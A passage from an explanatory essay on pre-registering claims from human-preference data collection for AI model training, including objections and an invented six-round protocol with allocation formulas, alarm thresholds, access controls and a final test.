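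The same approach suits annotators who skip comparisons. If they skip 5% of the final test, the team needs about 5,160 prompts to get 4,900 labels, and it can order the extra prompts without looking at which model is ahead. The claim covers only prompts that people were willing to judge. If they skip mostly because one model's answers are disturbing, leaving those comparisons out makes that model look better than it is, so the team should report the skipped comparisons too.

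### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried pre-registration on a small scale. At workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, reviewers judged proposals for experiments before the researchers ran them. In 2021, Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues suggested questions that researchers in natural language processing could answer in advance for different kinds of study.

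Pre-registration is more familiar in experiments on people who use AI systems, perhaps because these experiments borrow from psychology. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published a pre-registered experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. It measured persuasion and used a fixed design rather than an adaptive one.

No AI developer appears to have publicly pre-registered a preference-collection programme. Developers report their methods only after using them. Meta, for example, set its 65% limit on reward-model win rates after version 12 failed. Learning from the failure was sensible, but readers can't tell what limit the team would have chosen if a different version had failed. If Meta had registered the limit before version 13, later versions would have properly tested it.

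### Objections

Engineers have a good argument against registering the details of training. They need the freedom to fix a bug without waiting for a committee, and much of the value of working in rounds comes from noticing things that nobody expected. The argument is much weaker against registering a claim such as "people prefer our new model to the old one". That takes about a page, which covers the two models, the population of prompts, the annotators, the number of comparisons and the test. The team can train however it likes beforehand.

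The FDA also often accepts unplanned changes to a trial that respond only to information from outside it, such as a safety finding in another study, because these don't affect the validity of the analysis. But it is hard to prove that the interim results played no part unless the people deciding on the change haven't seen them. A feedback team could likewise react to a new law or a competitor's release without weakening its final claim, as long as it hasn't looked at any labels from the final test.

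Another objection is that people ignore their plans, and evidence from medicine supports it. When the COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Registration didn't prevent these discrepancies, but it let the project find them by providing a plan to compare each report with, which readers of an unregistered study don't have.

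Timestamped amendments make it easier to change a plan honestly. Suppose a vendor loses a third of its annotators in week three, and the team cuts the next round from 10,000 comparisons to 7,000. The team adds a dated entry to the plan that gives the reason and lists which results the decision-makers had seen. Readers will probably accept this change. They would be more suspicious of an entry that removes two categories of prompts from the final test a day after the team saw the model losing on them. Without dates, readers might not be able to tell that the second change was more suspect than the first.

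Competitors could learn from a public plan where a model is weak, what data the developer is buying and when it expects to release the model. Depositing the plan privately can solve most of this problem, and trial regulators already allow something similar. FDA accepts a protocol that gives only the general approach, with the exact algorithm in a document that fewer people have access to. The Open Science Framework, a free public registry, lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years.

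A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short string calculated from the document that changes if even a comma does. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the original. However, a developer could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the plan that worked, much as a developer on Arena could test many private variants and publish one score. An outside organisation could fix this by holding the plans and reporting how many it received.

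A registered comparison may also be a bad one. A developer could register a plan to test its model on its strongest categories against an outdated competitor, follow the plan and get an impressive result. Pre-registration would show only that the developer hadn't changed the comparison after seeing the result, so readers would still have to decide whether the estimand matters.

Formal registration is probably not worth the effort for a programme that makes no public claims. A dated internal document provides most of the benefit, because the people who need protection are the team's own managers, who will have to decide whether to believe the results.

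### An illustrative six-round protocol

The protocol below is an invented example. A team wants to train a new model and then claim that users prefer it to the model already in its product, the "released model". The team sorts users' prompts into 20 categories and buys 60,000 comparisons over six weekly rounds of 10,000. It also reserves 4,900 comparisons for the final test and pays for a small anchor set each week.

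The even portion of each weekly round consists of 2,000 comparisons between the current policy and the released model, with 100 in each category. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error in each category is 5 percentage points after one week and 2 points after six weeks, when the category has 600 comparisons. The six-week win rate is an average over six different policies, so it can show that a category was weak throughout but not how good the final model is.

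**Adaptive portion.** The other 8,000 comparisons are between two responses from the current policy. In the first round the team divides these equally as well, with 400 per category, because it doesn't yet know where the reward model struggles. Afterwards, category $k$ receives

$$n_k = 8{,}000\times\frac{s_k\,e_k}{\sum_j s_j\,e_j}$$

Here $s_k$ is the category's share of users' prompts. The error rate $e_k$ is the share of the category's on-policy labels so far that the reward model predicted wrongly before training on them. In round one, two models each train on half of the labels and predict the other half. Suppose coding makes up 10% of prompts with an error rate of 25%, medical questions make up 5% with an error rate of 40%, and the average error rate over users' prompts is 30%. Coding then gets about 667 of the 8,000 labels and medical questions about 533.

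Counting both portions, each category is guaranteed 500 labels in round one and at least 100 in each later round, or at least 1,000 in total. A program draws prompts at random within each category and records the propensities.

The formula uses all the on-policy labels so far because a smaller sample would make its allocation noisier. Suppose all 20 categories have the same traffic and a true error rate of 30%. If the team estimated each rate from 100 labels, the highest estimate would typically be about 39% and the lowest about 21%, so one category would get 1.8 times as many labels as another by chance alone. With 400 labels, the ratio falls to about 1.3. High error can also mean that people disagree, which more labels won't fix. The plan therefore caps each category at 1.5 times its traffic share of the 8,000.

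**Triggers.** Only four kinds of event change the plan's course:

| Event | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A round ends | The formula sets the next allocation | A program |
| A category's win rate against the released model falls by 15 points or more in a week | 300 of the next round's adaptive labels go to comparing the two models in that category | Analyst |
| Answers on the anchor set shift by 10 points or more | Collection pauses while the team checks the instructions and annotators | Annotation manager and analyst |
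| Someone confirms a dangerous pattern of responses | Annotators stop seeing that policy immediately | Safety lead |

The 15-point threshold balances false alarms against missed falls. The weekly change in a category has a standard error of about 7 points, so a category that hasn't changed has about a 1.7% chance of setting off the alarm. With 20 categories and five week-to-week changes, the team should expect one or two false alarms. It would have about a 76% chance of catching a real fall of 20 points. A 20-point threshold would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss half of such falls. The 15-point threshold is the better choice because a false alarm only redirects 300 labels.

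The plan has no rule for declaring success early, so it doesn't need stopping boundaries. The engineers decide everything else about training, including the learning rate, the penalty weight and which checkpoint to put forward at the end. They record these choices but don't have to predict them.

**Access.** The analyst works outside the training team and reports to a different manager.

| Role | Sees during the programme | Doesn't see |
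|---|---|---|
| Annotators | A prompt and two responses in random order | Model names or any results |
| Annotation manager | Speed, skipped comparisons, agreement and anchor results | Win rates |
| Training team | All labels from the six rounds | Prompts and labels from the final test |
| Analyst | All results from the six rounds, and the skip rate in the final test | Which model is winning the final test, until it ends |
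| Safety lead | Every response that annotators flag | Win rates in the final test, until it ends |

**Log.** For each comparison, the team stores:

- the prompt, its category and its propensity
- both responses, the exact version of the model behind each, and the order on the screen
- a code for the annotator and the version of the instructions
- the time and the answer, including skips
- any later decision to exclude the label, with the reason

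At the end of each week, the analyst locks the data, runs the formula, and saves the code, random seed and resulting allocation. ICH recommends considering a similar lock before interim analyses in trials. Labels that arrive after the lock go into the next round's data, so anyone can reproduce the allocation from the data the team had at the time. A separate file records who opened which results and every departure from the plan.

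For the final test, the training team freezes one checkpoint after round six. The analyst then draws prompts at random from the latest week of users' traffic, so that categories appear in their natural proportions. If one category made up 40% of traffic and the other 19 shared the rest equally, drawing equal numbers from each category instead would nearly double the standard error of the overall win rate.

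About 490 annotators each judge ten comparisons. Using many annotators reduces the effect of differences in taste, and the analysis accounts for the effect that remains. If that is negligible, the new model needs 2,519 wins out of 4,900, or 51.4%, to be significantly better in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A model with a true win rate of 52% has an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, compared with only 29% for a model with a true win rate of 51%.

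The team looks at the result once and publishes it either way. If the new model wins 2,500 comparisons, the team reports a win rate of 51.0% with an interval from 49.6% to 52.4%, and doesn't claim that users prefer the new model. It may still release the model, a decision it can reverse. To make that claim later, perhaps for a better checkpoint, the team has to register a new test and draw new prompts.
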